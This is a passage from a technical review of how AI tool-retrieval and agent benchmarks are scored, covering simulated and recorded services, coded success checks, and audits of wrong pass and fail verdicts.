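| ToolGen | 81.4% | 70.0% | 62.3% | 66.9% |
| HYSET (smaller version) | 82.1% | 77.0% | 65.1% | 69.7% |

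GPT-4 judged these pass rates. ToolLLaMA's retriever has 28 points higher recall than BM25 and more than three times the pass rate. Retrieval gains beyond that barely change the pass rate. ToolGen's recall of the annotated tools is 12.5 points higher than that of ToolLLaMA's retriever, but its pass rate is 1.8 points lower, a difference within one standard error (about two points for 600 requests). HYSET without feedback beats ToolLLaMA's retriever by 16 points in completeness but only 1 point in pass rate.

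Execution feedback, by contrast, improves the pass rate much more than completeness. Removing it from HYSET lowers the pass rate from 69.7% to 65.1%, a relative loss of 6.5%, but lowers completeness by only 0.7%. Giving ToolGen the same feedback also raises its pass rate by 4.6 points, but raises its completeness by less than one point. Hong and colleagues explain that the feedback rewards tool sets that work, whether or not they match the annotation.

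That is plausible, but a retriever can also learn other things from feedback. The training runs used recorded and simulated replies, so it could learn which services respond well in that environment. It could also learn which answers a language-model judge tends to accept. But the judge's preferences are unlikely to explain the whole result, because human annotators also gave HYSET the highest pass rate.

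Within the HYSET family, retrieval scores and task completion rise and fall together. Hong and colleagues weakened one part of the model at a time and kept the feedback.

| Version of HYSET | Completeness@5 | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| No term for how tools fit together | 67.4% | 58.0% |
| No learned matrix | 68.7% | 59.9% |
| One matrix for all set sizes | 73.7% | 64.4% |
| No regularisation | 75.3% | 68.9% |
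| Full model | 77.6% | 69.7% |

Here, a ten-point increase in completeness accompanies an increase of nearly twelve points in pass rate. However, the weakest version has higher completeness than ToolLLaMA's retriever but a pass rate six points lower. A completeness score may therefore be a fair guide for adjusting one retriever but a poor one for choosing between retrievers that work differently.

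One reason for the mismatch is that completeness@5 scores the five top-ranked tools, while HYSET gives its agent a set of variable size, on average about half as large. If HYSET ranks a needed tool fourth but leaves it out of the set, the task may fail even though the score stays the same. The smaller sets do not seem to hurt the full model, which passed slightly more often with them than with five tools.

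The agent in all these tests was ToolLLaMA-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. Its own limits, whatever tools it is given, may partly explain the plateau at around 64%. A current agent might make better use of the extra tools that ToolGen finds, or it might do just as well with the ones that ToolLLaMA's retriever returns, so the plateau could start at a higher or lower retrieval score.

Newer agents with nearly equal retrieval scores can also differ widely in how many tasks they complete. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) simulates a phone environment with 511 tools, in which users send photos and screenshots and the agent has to act on them. The agent finds tools with a simple keyword search, and recall is the share of tools in the reference solution that appear in its search results. The three strongest models had a recall of 87 to 88%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude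 4.5 Opus had nearly the same recall, but Sonnet completed 33.7% of the tasks and Opus 48.8%.

In this comparison, the reverse of the experiments above, the agent changes while retrieval quality stays about the same. Recall therefore cannot explain the 15-point gap between the two models. Ma and colleagues also conclude that finding tools is not the limiting factor for strong models. That is less certain, because even these models missed about one reference tool in eight, and nobody tested the effect of supplying the missing ones.

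Their analysis of failures supports the conclusion better. In 70 of Opus's 132 failures, the agent followed the right steps with the right tools but took wrong information from an image, for instance by misidentifying an object. A better retriever would not fix those runs. This proportion is specific to tasks with images, so it is weak evidence about text-only requests like the Tokyo trip.

### Why the two measures differ

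Substitute tools probably explain much of this. If two weather tools are equally good but the annotators marked only one, a retriever that learns to pick the marked tool gains recall without helping the agent. Zhu and colleagues' relabelling of ToolRet suggests that this affects trained retrievers most, and those are the retrievers on the plateau in Hong and colleagues' table.

Their figures also give a rough lower limit on how often completeness and success disagree. With ToolLLaMA's retriever, the pass rate is 64.1% and completeness is 61.1%. If the agent received the same five tools that the score covers, at least 3% of requests passed even though an annotated tool was missing. The agent may have used a substitute or answered from memory, or the judge may have accepted a bad answer. For ToolGen, completeness is higher than the pass rate, and on the same assumption at least 7.7% of requests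 failed with every annotated tool available. The true shares could be much higher, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the averages.

Distracting tools can also reduce task completion without lowering recall or completeness, which don't count them. Zhang describes an experiment by Song and Wei on skills, which raise the same problem. They took 38 task-model combinations in which every available skill had helped, and when they enlarged the library to 202 skills, the pass rate fell by 21 points. They attributed 14 points to the agent choosing worse skills and 7 to the longer context, though the interval for the 7-point estimate is −13 to +25. Some of the fall may be a statistical artefact, because they picked cases in which the skills had done well. If they measured the starting pass rate in the same runs they used to pick the cases, part of that rate was luck that would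 not repeat.

Distractors seem to matter less when the agent sees a short list of tools. In LiveMCPBench, Claude Sonnet 4 did equally well with five and ten tools per search. In MM-ToolSandBox, Ma and colleagues gradually merged the 511 tools into as few as 30 broader ones without changing what the tools could do, and success rates showed no clear trend. Both systems let the agent search on demand, so a large library did not crowd the prompt.

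Another cause is that the retriever finds only some of the tools a task needs, but the effect depends on whether the agent can search again. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a user wants a refund for a cancelled flight. The retriever finds the tool that issues refunds, but not the ones that look up the booking, the flight's status and the refund policy. This is a failure under the completeness metric, but an agent that can search again may see the refund call fail, look for the missing tools and finish the task.

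This may explain a second disagreement in the *FitText* results. With GPT-5.4-mini, the two best search methods were statistically indistinguishable on ToolRet, where each method is scored on a single retrieval step, but 6.7 points apart on StableToolBench, where the agent had to complete the task. A score for one step does not measure any benefit from later searches. However, the two benchmarks also use different requests and libraries, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

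An agent can also have access to the right tools and not use them. In MM-ToolSandBox, the strongest models called only 81 to 83% of the reference tools, about five percentage points less than the share they had found. In LiveMCPBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro searched 1.35 times per task on average and used 0.99 tools, although the tasks typically require several, and it completed 41% of them. Searching more does not guarantee success, however. GPT-5 searched almost as often as Claude Sonnet 4 (2.91 times against 2.98) and made more tool calls, but completed 53% of the tasks against Sonnet's 79%.

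Comparing runs in which the agent searched with runs in which it did not is an unreliable test of whether searching helps. The two groups differ in difficulty, since agents may search more when they are stuck. Pairing each run with another run on the same task without the search feature removes that difference, but Zhang shows that it can still mislead. Suppose that searching has no effect and every run passes with probability 0.5, but the agent happens to search in exactly the runs that pass. Among the tasks on which it searched, the runs with the search feature all pass and the independent runs without it pass half the time, so the feature appears to add 50 percentage points.

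Comparisons on real data can conflict for related reasons. Zhang cites a study by Cho and Park of 17 models on coding and mathematics tasks. It found that when a model retrieves a skill, it can succeed more often than on tasks where it retrieves none, but less often than on the same tasks with skills switched off. Comparing the average success rate over all tasks with skills on and with skills off avoids this problem.

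Finally, some requests do not need the retrieved material, and better retrieval cannot raise the pass rate on those. In SkillsBench, another study that Zhang covers, agents passed 33.9% of tasks without skills and 50.5% with skills that people had selected for each task. A third study, SkillApt, compared always loading the top search result with loading a skill only when it seemed worthwhile. Accuracy was 83.8% either way, although the selective version loaded a skill for only 31.5% of the questions, so leaving the skill out for the rest did no net harm.

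The ToolBench experiments do not show how many requests an agent can answer without tools, because the main comparisons by Shi and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues always gave the agent tools. The 7-billion-parameter agent passed only 19% of the time with the poor tools BM25 retrieved, which suggests that it can answer few requests on its own. A current model knows far more and might answer more of them from memory, and a judge might accept those answers if they look plausible. Running the agent without tools would show how many passes are credited to a retriever that did not contribute to them.

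## Running the tools on live, recorded and simulated services

In the Tokyo trip, the retriever may find Flight and the agent may call it with the right cities and dates, but the run still fails if the flight service is down. The verdict then counts against a retriever and an agent that made no mistake. Requests that need several tools are the most likely to fail this way. If each service works 60% of the time, independently of the others, all four services for the Tokyo trip work in only 13% of runs.

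Outages also distort comparisons between retrievers. If half of the requests fail whatever the retriever returns, a real difference of ten points shrinks to about five. If the outages hit tools that one retriever returns more often, the other gets an advantage unrelated to retrieval. Benchmark builders can call the real services and accept these distortions, replay recorded replies, or have a language model imitate the services, but each option introduces its own errors.

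### How live services decay

*StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested all 16,464 services in ToolBench. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the calls, and the researchers sorted the replies by keyword.

| Result of the call | Services | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 7,311 | 44.4% |
| Parsing error on the benchmark's side | 4,247 | 25.8% |
| No connection | 2,426 | 14.7% |
| Not authorised | 1,058 | 6.4% |
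| Parameters changed | 591 | 3.6% |
| Not found | 583 | 3.5% |
| Other | 248 | 1.5% |

Mo and colleagues overstate the loss of services in ToolBench when they cite this survey as evidence that 55.6% are no longer available. Nearly half of the failed calls came from the benchmark's own faulty processing of the documentation, which Guo and colleagues later fixed. Excluding those calls, about 60% succeeded. GPT-4 Turbo may also have caused some of the remaining failures by supplying wrong arguments, which can look like changed parameters.

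The researchers also reran published systems on one group of ToolBench requests. With depth-first search, ToolLLaMA's pass rate fell from the reported 57.0% to 34.0%, while ChatGPT's fell only from 54.5% to 53.2%, putting ChatGPT ahead. Dead services alone don't easily explain this, because both agents faced the same ones. ToolLLaMA may handle errors worse, and the judge was also unreliable.

To isolate the effect of outages, Guo and colleagues disabled 10%, 20% and 50% of the tools that still worked. Any call to a disabled tool returned a message saying that the service had produced nothing useful. Pass rates fell considerably as more tools were disabled, even though the agents and requests stayed the same.

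Temporary faults seem to do less damage. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) injected timeouts, rate limits and incomplete replies into simulated services, at a setting meant to disrupt 15 to 20% of calls. A ReACT agent's reliability fell by 7.5%, and the agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults. The study used only 20 tasks and older models, but the result makes sense because retrying helps after a timeout but not when a service has shut down.

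Newer services built on MCP change quickly as well. In *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), the share of remote MCP servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. Developers had modified or deprecated 54.6% of the initial tools by the latest versions.

A service can also keep working but return different results. *ProbeID* (2026) probed 59 tools on real MCP servers and found that four behaved differently a day later, beyond their usual variation. Three of the four belonged to a weather server, whose replies should change. Such changes are harmless to users but make stored reference answers wrong.

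Changes in outside packages, services or web content can break a good part of a benchmark over months. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, which found that 28 tasks, roughly a third of the total, needed repair. Such changes had affected 43% of those 28 tasks.

### StableToolBench's virtual server

Guo and colleagues responded by placing a program, which they call a virtual API server, between the agent and the services. It handles each call as follows:

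1. It looks in a cache for a reply to the same service with the same arguments. If there is one, the agent receives it.
2. Otherwise it calls the real service.
3. If the real service fails, GPT-4 Turbo imitates it, using the service's documentation and up to five recorded calls as examples.
4. The server stores the new reply, whether real or imitated, for later runs.

By February 2024 the cache held 164,980 replies, after the researchers filtered out most failed calls. About 83% came from their new experiments and the rest from runs that ToolBench released.

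They then repeated the outage experiment, this time sending calls for disabled tools straight to the simulator. The pass rates below cover only requests that a panel of models judged solvable.

| Agent | No tools disabled | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0613), single chain | 49.1% | 48.7% | 51.2% | 49.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0613), depth-first search | 68.1% | 70.9% | 67.5% | 67.3% |
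| GPT-4 Turbo, single chain | 60.8% | 62.8% | 64.2% | 62.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, depth-first search | 73.2% | 76.7% | 76.0% | 74.2% |

The scores barely change, even with half of the tools disabled. This shows that the server makes results repeatable, as intended, but a simulator that always made tasks easy for the agent would produce equally stable scores.

The simulator's prompt instructs GPT-4 Turbo to leave the error field empty and to write a reply of 100 to 200 words with "practical content". If the recorded examples are mostly errors, the model is instructed to ignore them and invent something better. An agent may therefore receive a detailed, useful reply after sending a bad argument that a real service would reject.

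The pass rate also depends on the simulator. Changing the version and temperature of the GPT-4 Turbo simulator moved one agent's pass rate between 73.2% and 77.3%. Guo and colleagues consider this acceptable given the variation in the judge's verdicts. But the range is wider than the spread among the trained retrievers in Hong and colleagues' comparison before execution feedback, so readers can't safely compare retrievers from papers that use different simulators.

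### Gaps in the recordings

A cache works well for agents that make calls similar to those of the agents that filled it. When Guo and colleagues reran four systems whose earlier runs were in the cache, it supplied 96.5 to 97.0% of the replies. For newer models, it supplied 88 to 91% with a single chain and 76 to 78% with depth-first search, which makes more unusual calls.

A large cache can also miss most of the calls that systems make. An earlier version of the cache held 92% of the final recordings, but its hit rate was only about 35% for every system. The remaining 8% must have included most of the calls the systems needed, presumably because those recordings came from recent runs on the same test requests.

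All of these tests changed the agent or the search procedure, not the retriever. Changing the retriever would probably cause more misses, because a new retriever can give the agent tools that nobody has called before. If it returns CheapFlight for the Tokyo trip and all earlier agents used Flight, the cache contains no response for CheapFlight. Nobody seems to have measured this effect by swapping retrievers on a fixed set of recordings and counting the misses.

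When an agent makes a call that has no recording, the effect on the verdict depends on how the benchmark responds. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) built the tasks in *DynamicMCPBench* from successful runs on 121 live MCP servers, and they replay those recordings to test other models. A call with no recording returns an error. An agent may reorder steps or make extra calls, but it fails if it takes a route that the recorded run never took. They accept this because live scoring would make a model's result depend on the day of the test.

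Replaying recorded responses is reasonable for comparing models that all receive the same tools, but much riskier for comparing retrievers. In their main test, Kamiński and colleagues gave the agent the tools it needed plus some distractors. When the agent had to find those tools in the full catalogue of 1,168, accuracy fell by 16 to 23 points. Most of the fall may well reflect the difficulty of finding tools. But if those runs also relied on replay, some agents may have found a good substitute and received an error because nobody had recorded its responses.

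Other benchmarks use a language model to fill the gaps. *Firefly* (2026) describes a simulator that returns a recorded reply if a new call means the same as a recorded one, adapts a recorded reply if the call differs in a minor detail, such as asking for CSV instead of JSON, and returns an error if the meaning differs. In its evaluation, 78.9% of the replies that reached the agent were exact copies of real output. The simulator handles differences in wording well, but a call to a new tool would still return an error.

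*GroupTravelBench* (2026) has a cache of 253,533 entries, but some calls still miss it because their arguments differ slightly from the recorded ones. A language model then writes a reply based on the eight most similar recordings. The program keeps these generated replies in a separate file, so the main cache contains only real ones. StableToolBench stores both kinds together, so later agents can receive an invented exchange rate as if it were a recording.

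A miss can therefore lower or raise a new retriever's score. Under strict replay, an unusual but valid tool fails automatically. With a simulator that always returns a useful response, the same tool works even if the real service shut down years ago. This may have inflated the gains in Zheng and colleagues' *FitText*, which were measured on StableToolBench. Searching repeatedly probably leads the agent to more unrecorded tools, and such a simulator would make those tools look more useful than they are. Nobody has checked whether this happened.

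### Plausible replies and true ones

To test how realistic their simulator was, Guo and colleagues showed three annotators pairs of replies for 70 services, one real and one simulated, and asked which looked more genuine. The annotators often could not tell, and when they chose, they picked the simulated reply more often than the real one. In a separate check, a person judged 90% of 50 simulated replies to be consistent with the documentation.

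These tests measure plausibility, which the researchers argue is enough because a simulated weather service only needs to give a reasonable temperature, not today's. That argument holds for testing whether an agent can use a weather tool, but it is less convincing when one invented reply has to agree with another. If the hotel search reports an available room but the booking tool has no record of that hotel, the agent fails because of a contradiction that a real service would not produce.

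A year later, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, compared simulated replies directly with real ones and acknowledged a significant gap. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, MirrorAPI, on 95,272 pairs of calls and replies from 7,437 services. They kept around 10,000 failed calls so that the model would learn to reject bad arguments. The scores below are BLEU scores, which measure how much two texts overlap in short word sequences, on a scale from 0 to 100.

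| Simulator | Services from MirrorAPI's training | New services, successful calls | New services, failed calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 10.0–14.8 | 13.4 | 10.7 |
| o1-preview with a prompt | 12.1–15.9 | 19.2 | 8.4 |
| MirrorAPI | 74.2–86.3 | 35.6 | 89.9 |

MirrorAPI's replies are close to the real ones for services in its training recordings. For successful calls to new services, it still beats the prompted models, but by much less. Training therefore helps least on tools outside the recordings, where a new retriever would need it most. BLEU is a crude measure, though, because it marks down a correct reply in different words and barely marks down a wrong number in the right format.

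The last column supports the worry that simulators can be too helpful. GPT-4o rated how well each reply followed the documentation and the request. On calls that the real service had rejected, prompted GPT-4o averaged 2.1 out of 10 and MirrorAPI averaged 8.3. Prompted GPT-4o probably scored low because it answered many of these calls as if they had succeeded.

Simulators can also be too strict. *MCP-Persona* (2026) recreated the state behind real calls and compared simulated tools with the real ones. A plain baseline simulator often rejected valid calls because it imposed restrictions that the real tools don't have, and its F1 score was only 53.3% (100% would be perfect agreement). The paper's own simulated tools, which run as code, did much better.

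For a simulator, keeping track of changes is harder than answering a single question. *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) used a language-model judge to check 26,716 simulated replies, and the judge accepted 96.0% of them. It accepted 88.7% of the replies that depended on an earlier change, such as reading a booking the agent had just made. The runs averaged 27 calls, so at a 96% acceptance rate, only about a third of runs would be free of errors if errors were independent. The sample included only successful runs, which probably makes the simulator look more reliable than it is.

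Few researchers have measured how such errors affect the verdict. *Gecko* (2026) reports a test in which a language-model judge assessed multi-turn tasks using either real or simulated replies.

| Replies | Successful runs that the judge accepted | Failed runs that the judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 96.7% | 87.5% |
| Simulated | 91.3% | 87.5% |

In this test, simulation raised false fails from 3.3% to 8.7% of successful runs and left false passes unchanged. That is mildly reassuring, but the test covered only one simulator and one judge, and it doesn't show whether the extra errors affect different retrievers equally.

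*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) also warns that simulators and graders can share blind spots. If similar models write the flight service's replies and judge the agent's answer, both may accept a flight number that no airline uses. The paper proposes confirming any improvement seen in simulation with a small trial on the live system. It does not demonstrate the shared blind spots empirically, and the figures from *Gecko* give the concern no particular support, since false passes did not rise.

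### Packaging real MCP servers

Some newer benchmarks run real MCP servers in Docker containers, which are packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run. The container keeps the server's own code fixed, so every agent gets the same tools with the same descriptions.

For LiveMCPBench, Mo and colleagues started with 5,588 server configurations from a marketplace, removed those that required an access key, and vetted the rest by hand, keeping 70 servers with 527 tools. The benchmark is easy to repeat because other researchers can run the whole set without registering anywhere. However, it covers a narrower range of services, since those that hold private mail or calendars normally require a login.

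The library contains many more servers and tools than the tasks require, as real ones do. The annotators needed only 55 servers and 150 tools to solve all 95 tasks.

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, includes services that require accounts, such as Slack, Notion and Airtable. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks on 36 servers with 220 tools. The agent sees between 6 and 37 tools per task, with an average of about four that it needs and eleven distractors.

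In one task, the user wants the abstract of a research paper and some details of an advertising campaign from a Notion database. The agent needs one tool that searches for papers and two that search Notion. The distractors include three other Notion tools, which retrieve a page, a block or a database, and several Slack tools. The task tests whether the agent can choose among similar tools, but not whether a retriever can find the right ones, because people have already shortened the list.

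Both benchmarks still depend on live services. For example, a container fixes the code of a weather tool, but the tool still gets its forecast from a live source. Mo and colleagues checked that their online tools fetch current data. Bandi and colleagues pin each server to an exact version and restart the containers between tasks so that anything left over from one task doesn't affect the next. They still warn that some tasks may become unsolvable or trivially easy as the services change. They describe their results as a snapshot from May 2026 and plan to publish new scores when they detect such changes.

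This kind of drift is manageable in a comparison of retrievers if they all run on the same requests at about the same time. Scores from May and November are harder to compare, even if the containers are identical.

### Tools that break their promises

A stable, available service may still not work as described. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, the September 2026 audit, examined 34 state-changing tools in four benchmarks. The researchers turned each tool's description into a list of conditions. For most tools, a program then started a fresh environment, called the tool and compared the stored data before and after. The researchers confirmed seven defects by reading the code.

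| Benchmark | Tool | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench (patient records) | Write to a record | Reports success but writes nothing |
| τ²-bench (customer service), telecom | Add data to a phone line | Accepts suspended lines, although the line must be active |
| τ²-bench, airline | Cancel a reservation | Never releases the seats |
| AgentDojo (resistance to malicious instructions) | Update a scheduled payment | Cannot turn off repetition, but reports an update |
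| AgentDojo | Reserve a rental car | Does not store the end time |
| AgentDojo | Invite a user to Slack | Never sends the invitation |
| MM-ToolSandbox (tasks with images) | Browse social content on Venmo | Ignores the requested sort order |

The MedAgentBench defect is the most serious because the grader relies on it. The benchmark's developers chose not to carry out writes and documented this in their paper, but the agent still receives the message "POST request accepted and executed successfully". The grader treats that message as evidence of the write and doesn't check the patient's record for the change in any of the 150 tasks that involve an action. The published success rates on these tasks, from 0% to 71.33%, therefore measure whether the agent sent the right request, and a real hospital system might have rejected some of those requests.

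In the telecom case, the tool's description requires an active line, but someone had disabled the code that checks this. When the researchers tried to add 40 GB to a suspended line, the tool added the data, created a bill for $80 and reported success.

They then tested whether the benchmark's evaluator could detect the fault. In the 1,120 tasks whose reference solution adds data to a line, they inserted a step that suspends the line beforehand and another that reactivates it afterwards. The evaluator passed all 1,120 runs with the faulty tool and failed all of them with a repaired tool that rejects suspended lines.

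The first result is more informative. The evaluator checks the final amount of data, so it cannot detect that the agent added the data when this was forbidden. The second result is partly due to the fixed script. When the repaired tool refuses the request, the script continues anyway and the customer ends up without the data, so a fail is defensible. A real agent could read the refusal, reactivate the line and try again.

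The researchers designed these runs to trigger the defect, and none of the reference solutions they examined triggers it. The experiment shows that the evaluator can reward faulty behaviour, but it does not measure how often this happens, and the audit does not link any published score to the defect. In a comparison of retrievers, a faulty tool matters most when one retriever returns it and another returns a sound substitute. The retriever that returns the faulty tool may then score higher because its agent's calls are never refused.

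The seven defects also can't be used to estimate a general rate, because the researchers chose two of the benchmarks knowing they had problems. The researchers report a rate only for AgentDojo, where they extended the audit to all 25 state-changing tools and found that at least 5 don't behave as their descriptions say. The true number may be higher, since the checking program caught 11 of the 51 defects that the researchers planted in real tools to test it.

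## Checking success with code

Even when every tool works as described, a benchmark must still check whether the run fulfilled the request, and many do this with ordinary code. A coded check takes very little compute and always returns the same result for the same trajectory, which a language-model judge may not. But it compares only what its author chose to compare, usually against a single solution written in advance. The result can be wrong when an agent finds a good solution the author didn't foresee, or when the prepared solution is mistaken.

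Most coded checks match the agent's calls against reference calls, compare the end state with a reference state, search the answer for required text, or test separate conditions on the end state. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses all four. In this benchmark, a language model plays a customer who chats with the agent. The agent has to follow a written company policy and uses tools to read and change a database.

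### Matching the calls

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) is the best-known benchmark that matches calls against a reference. In its simpler tasks, the model reads a request and some tool descriptions and writes a call. BFCL parses the call into an abstract syntax tree, which separates the function's name from its arguments, and checks that the name and argument values match the reference. Spacing and layout don't affect the result.

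This check works well when only one call makes sense. In the Tokyo trip example, a real weather service might accept "Tokyo", "Tokyo, Japan" or a postcode, but the check rejects any form its author did not list. Because no tool has to run, the check can also accept a call that would achieve nothing. It gives the same result even if the weather service is down or the agent would have misread the reply.

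For tasks with several turns, BFCL runs the calls in simulated environments and compares the state they produce. τ²-bench offers a looser form of call matching that only requires each reference call to appear somewhere in the trajectory. The agent can make extra calls, but it still fails if it reaches the goal with a different tool.

### Comparing the end state

For τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks, annotators write a series of reference actions. The evaluator runs these on a fresh copy of the database, then compares a hash of the result with a hash of the database the agent left. A hash is a short fingerprint that differs if any field differs. The agent can look things up in any order and as often as it likes, because lookups don't change the database.

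The hash covers the whole database, including details that the customer left open. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an airline booking that could properly include either no checked bags or three free ones, but the benchmark accepted only the version without bags.

An agent can also fail an end-state comparison because the simulated customer made a mistake. Barres and colleagues found critical errors by the simulated customer in 12% of retail conversations. If the customer confirms the wrong item, an agent that exchanges it leaves the database in the wrong state and fails.

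Cuadron and colleagues used τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, to study which deviations from the reference lead to failure. With Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, each extra or missing state-changing call cut the odds of success by 96%, and each extra or missing lookup by 19%. They conclude that agents fail mainly at state-changing steps. But this result is partly due to the scoring, which compares databases. Lookups don't change the database, so a bad lookup affects the score only if it leads to a wrong change or a wrong answer.

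### Searching the answer for text

Answers to the customer's questions don't change the database, so comparing end states misses errors in them. τ²-bench therefore also searches the agent's messages for required text, such as an amount of money. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains that airline and retail runs pass only if they satisfy both checks. An agent that changes the right records but gives the wrong amount fails. Requiring both checks also rejects more good runs than either would alone. If each check wrongly rejected 5% of good runs, independently of the other, the pair would reject nearly 10%.

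The search matches only exact text. An agent that converts 2,000 dollars might write "310,000 yen" or "about 310 thousand yen", and a search for "310,000" finds only the first. The same search would accept an answer that gives 310,000 yen as the price of a flight and gets the conversion wrong.

### Testing separate conditions

τ²-bench's telecom tasks use conditions instead. If a customer's phone has no service, the check asserts that the final status is "connected" and ignores the rest of the database. Barres and colleagues built these tasks from small parts, each with one function that creates a problem (switching on airplane mode), one that solves it and one that tests the solution. Combining the parts gave 2,285 tasks, of which the standard benchmark uses 114.

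Before any agent runs, their program also checks that the conditions hold after the reference solution and that the task remains unsolved until every step of that solution is complete. This guards against impossible tasks and tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing.

Conditions cannot detect damage that nobody thought to test for. An agent that restores a customer's mobile data by moving them to a more expensive plan passes unless a condition checks the plan. The run that added data to a suspended phone line passed for the same reason.

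*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often coded checks reject good work. It examines 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. The agents in these benchmarks operate websites and desktop programs instead of calling tools, but the checks are similar. Two language models labelled every run, and two groups of people then reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed.

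| Benchmark | What the check inspects | Failures examined | Good runs rejected | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the computer | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | Answer text, web address, page state | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | Records and fields in a business system | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Answer text | 23 | 0 | 5 |

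Overall, 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong. WorkArena's conditions on individual records did best, but with only 24 runs the true error rate could be as high as 14%. OSWorld also uses task-specific conditions on the end state, and it rejected 8 good runs because they solved the task in ways the conditions didn't allow for. So such conditions help only if their author anticipates the different ways to solve the task. Dong and colleagues did not look at runs marked as successes, so their study can't show which check wrongly accepts the most runs.

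### An audit of 496 runs

In July 2026, Vaghasiya and colleagues published an audit of benchmark verdicts, looking for both wrong passes and wrong failures. They examined 496 runs, one per task, from four benchmarks, two of which (BFCL v4 and τ²-bench) rely mainly on coded checks. Three experts independently read each run's request, calls, replies, state changes and final answer, and judged whether the agent had achieved what the user wanted. They resolved their differences by adjudication. A disagreement is any run in which this judgement *H*(*τ*) differs from the benchmark's verdict *E*(*τ*).

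| Benchmark | Agent | Runs | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| τ²-bench | Kimi-K2.6 | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| All four benchmarks | – | 496 | 92 (18.5%) |

The other 41 disagreements came from the two benchmarks that use language-model judges. Accounting only for sampling error, the range is about 15 to 26% for BFCL and 6 to 17% for τ²-bench.

The experts' own verdicts may contain errors too. The review took 89 hours, or about 11 minutes per run. If all three experts read every run, each spent less than four minutes on it on average, which is not much for a long conversation with many calls. The paper doesn't report how often they agreed before adjudication. Because each benchmark ran with a single agent, the audit can't show whether the errors favour some agents over others.

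Vaghasiya and colleagues looked more closely at 50 multi-turn BFCL tasks, 25 of which the benchmark had marked as failed. BFCL attributed 20 of these failures to a mismatch in the simulator's state and 5 to an empty response. Some mismatches reflected real mistakes by the agent, such as leaving out a required action. Others came from differences in punctuation or in fields unrelated to the request. BFCL also stopped some runs at the first mismatch, before the agent reached a later step that would have corrected it. The paper doesn't divide BFCL's 40 errors into false passes and false fails, so it is unclear whether the benchmark overrates or underrates the agent.

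On τ²-bench, eight errors were false fails and three were false passes, so the benchmark understated Kimi-K2.6's pass rate by 5 runs in 112, or 4.5 percentage points. The pass rate looks more accurate than the individual verdicts because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out.

### A correct answer that fails

In Task 7, one of the false fails, a customer wants to cancel two flight reservations and asks what their other upcoming flights cost in total. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answers $708. The database and all five expected actions match the reference, but the run fails because the answer does not contain "1628". That total includes reservations the customer had just asked to cancel.

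A more flexible text search would not have helped, because the expected amount was wrong. A language-model judge given $1,628 as the reference answer might also have rejected the run.

Vaghasiya and colleagues label their τ²-bench runs as retail, but Task 7 involves flights and reservations, which belong to the airline domain. The retail database contains products and orders. The airline domain has only 50 tasks, so most of the 112 runs must come from elsewhere, and 112 is close to the retail domain's 115 tasks. Either the sample mixes the two domains or Task 7 comes from outside it. The airline tasks contain more errors, so the 9.8% may be too low for them.

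### An idle agent that passes

Task 10 has a false pass. A customer asks to return two orders, and the agent hands the customer over to a human employee without using the return tool. The run passes because the expected database is identical to the starting one.

The experts called this a failure, but whether it was one depends on the shop's policy, which the paper doesn't quote. An unchanged expected state may mean that the policy forbids the request and the agent should refuse it. Even then, the check cannot distinguish an agent that applied the policy from one that gave up.

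Such tasks are common in the airline domain. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. An agent that outputs all the data, which satisfies some text searches, passes 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks.

When a task's correct outcome is an unchanged database, a comparison of retrievers can favor the worse one. An agent that never receives the tool for returning items cannot make a return, so it leaves the database unchanged and passes. Reporting an idle agent's score next to each retriever's would show how much an agent can score by doing nothing. Scoring the tasks that require a change separately would be stricter.

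### Mistakes in the answer key

Cuadron and colleagues reviewed every airline and retail task in τ-bench by hand. They estimate that errors in the tasks limited the achievable score to about 70% on airline tasks and 92% on retail tasks. In one retail task, the reference solution exchanges an item for the identical item, which the shop's policy forbids. In an airline task, the reference solution issues a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only if the customer changes or cancels the reservation, and this customer has done neither. To pass that task, an agent must break the policy in the same way.

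They also found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions were too vague. One instruction is to pay with "the credit card", but the simulated customer has two cards on file and the benchmark accepts only one. They corrected the reference solutions, clarified the instructions and tested three models on the original and revised benchmarks.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
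|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

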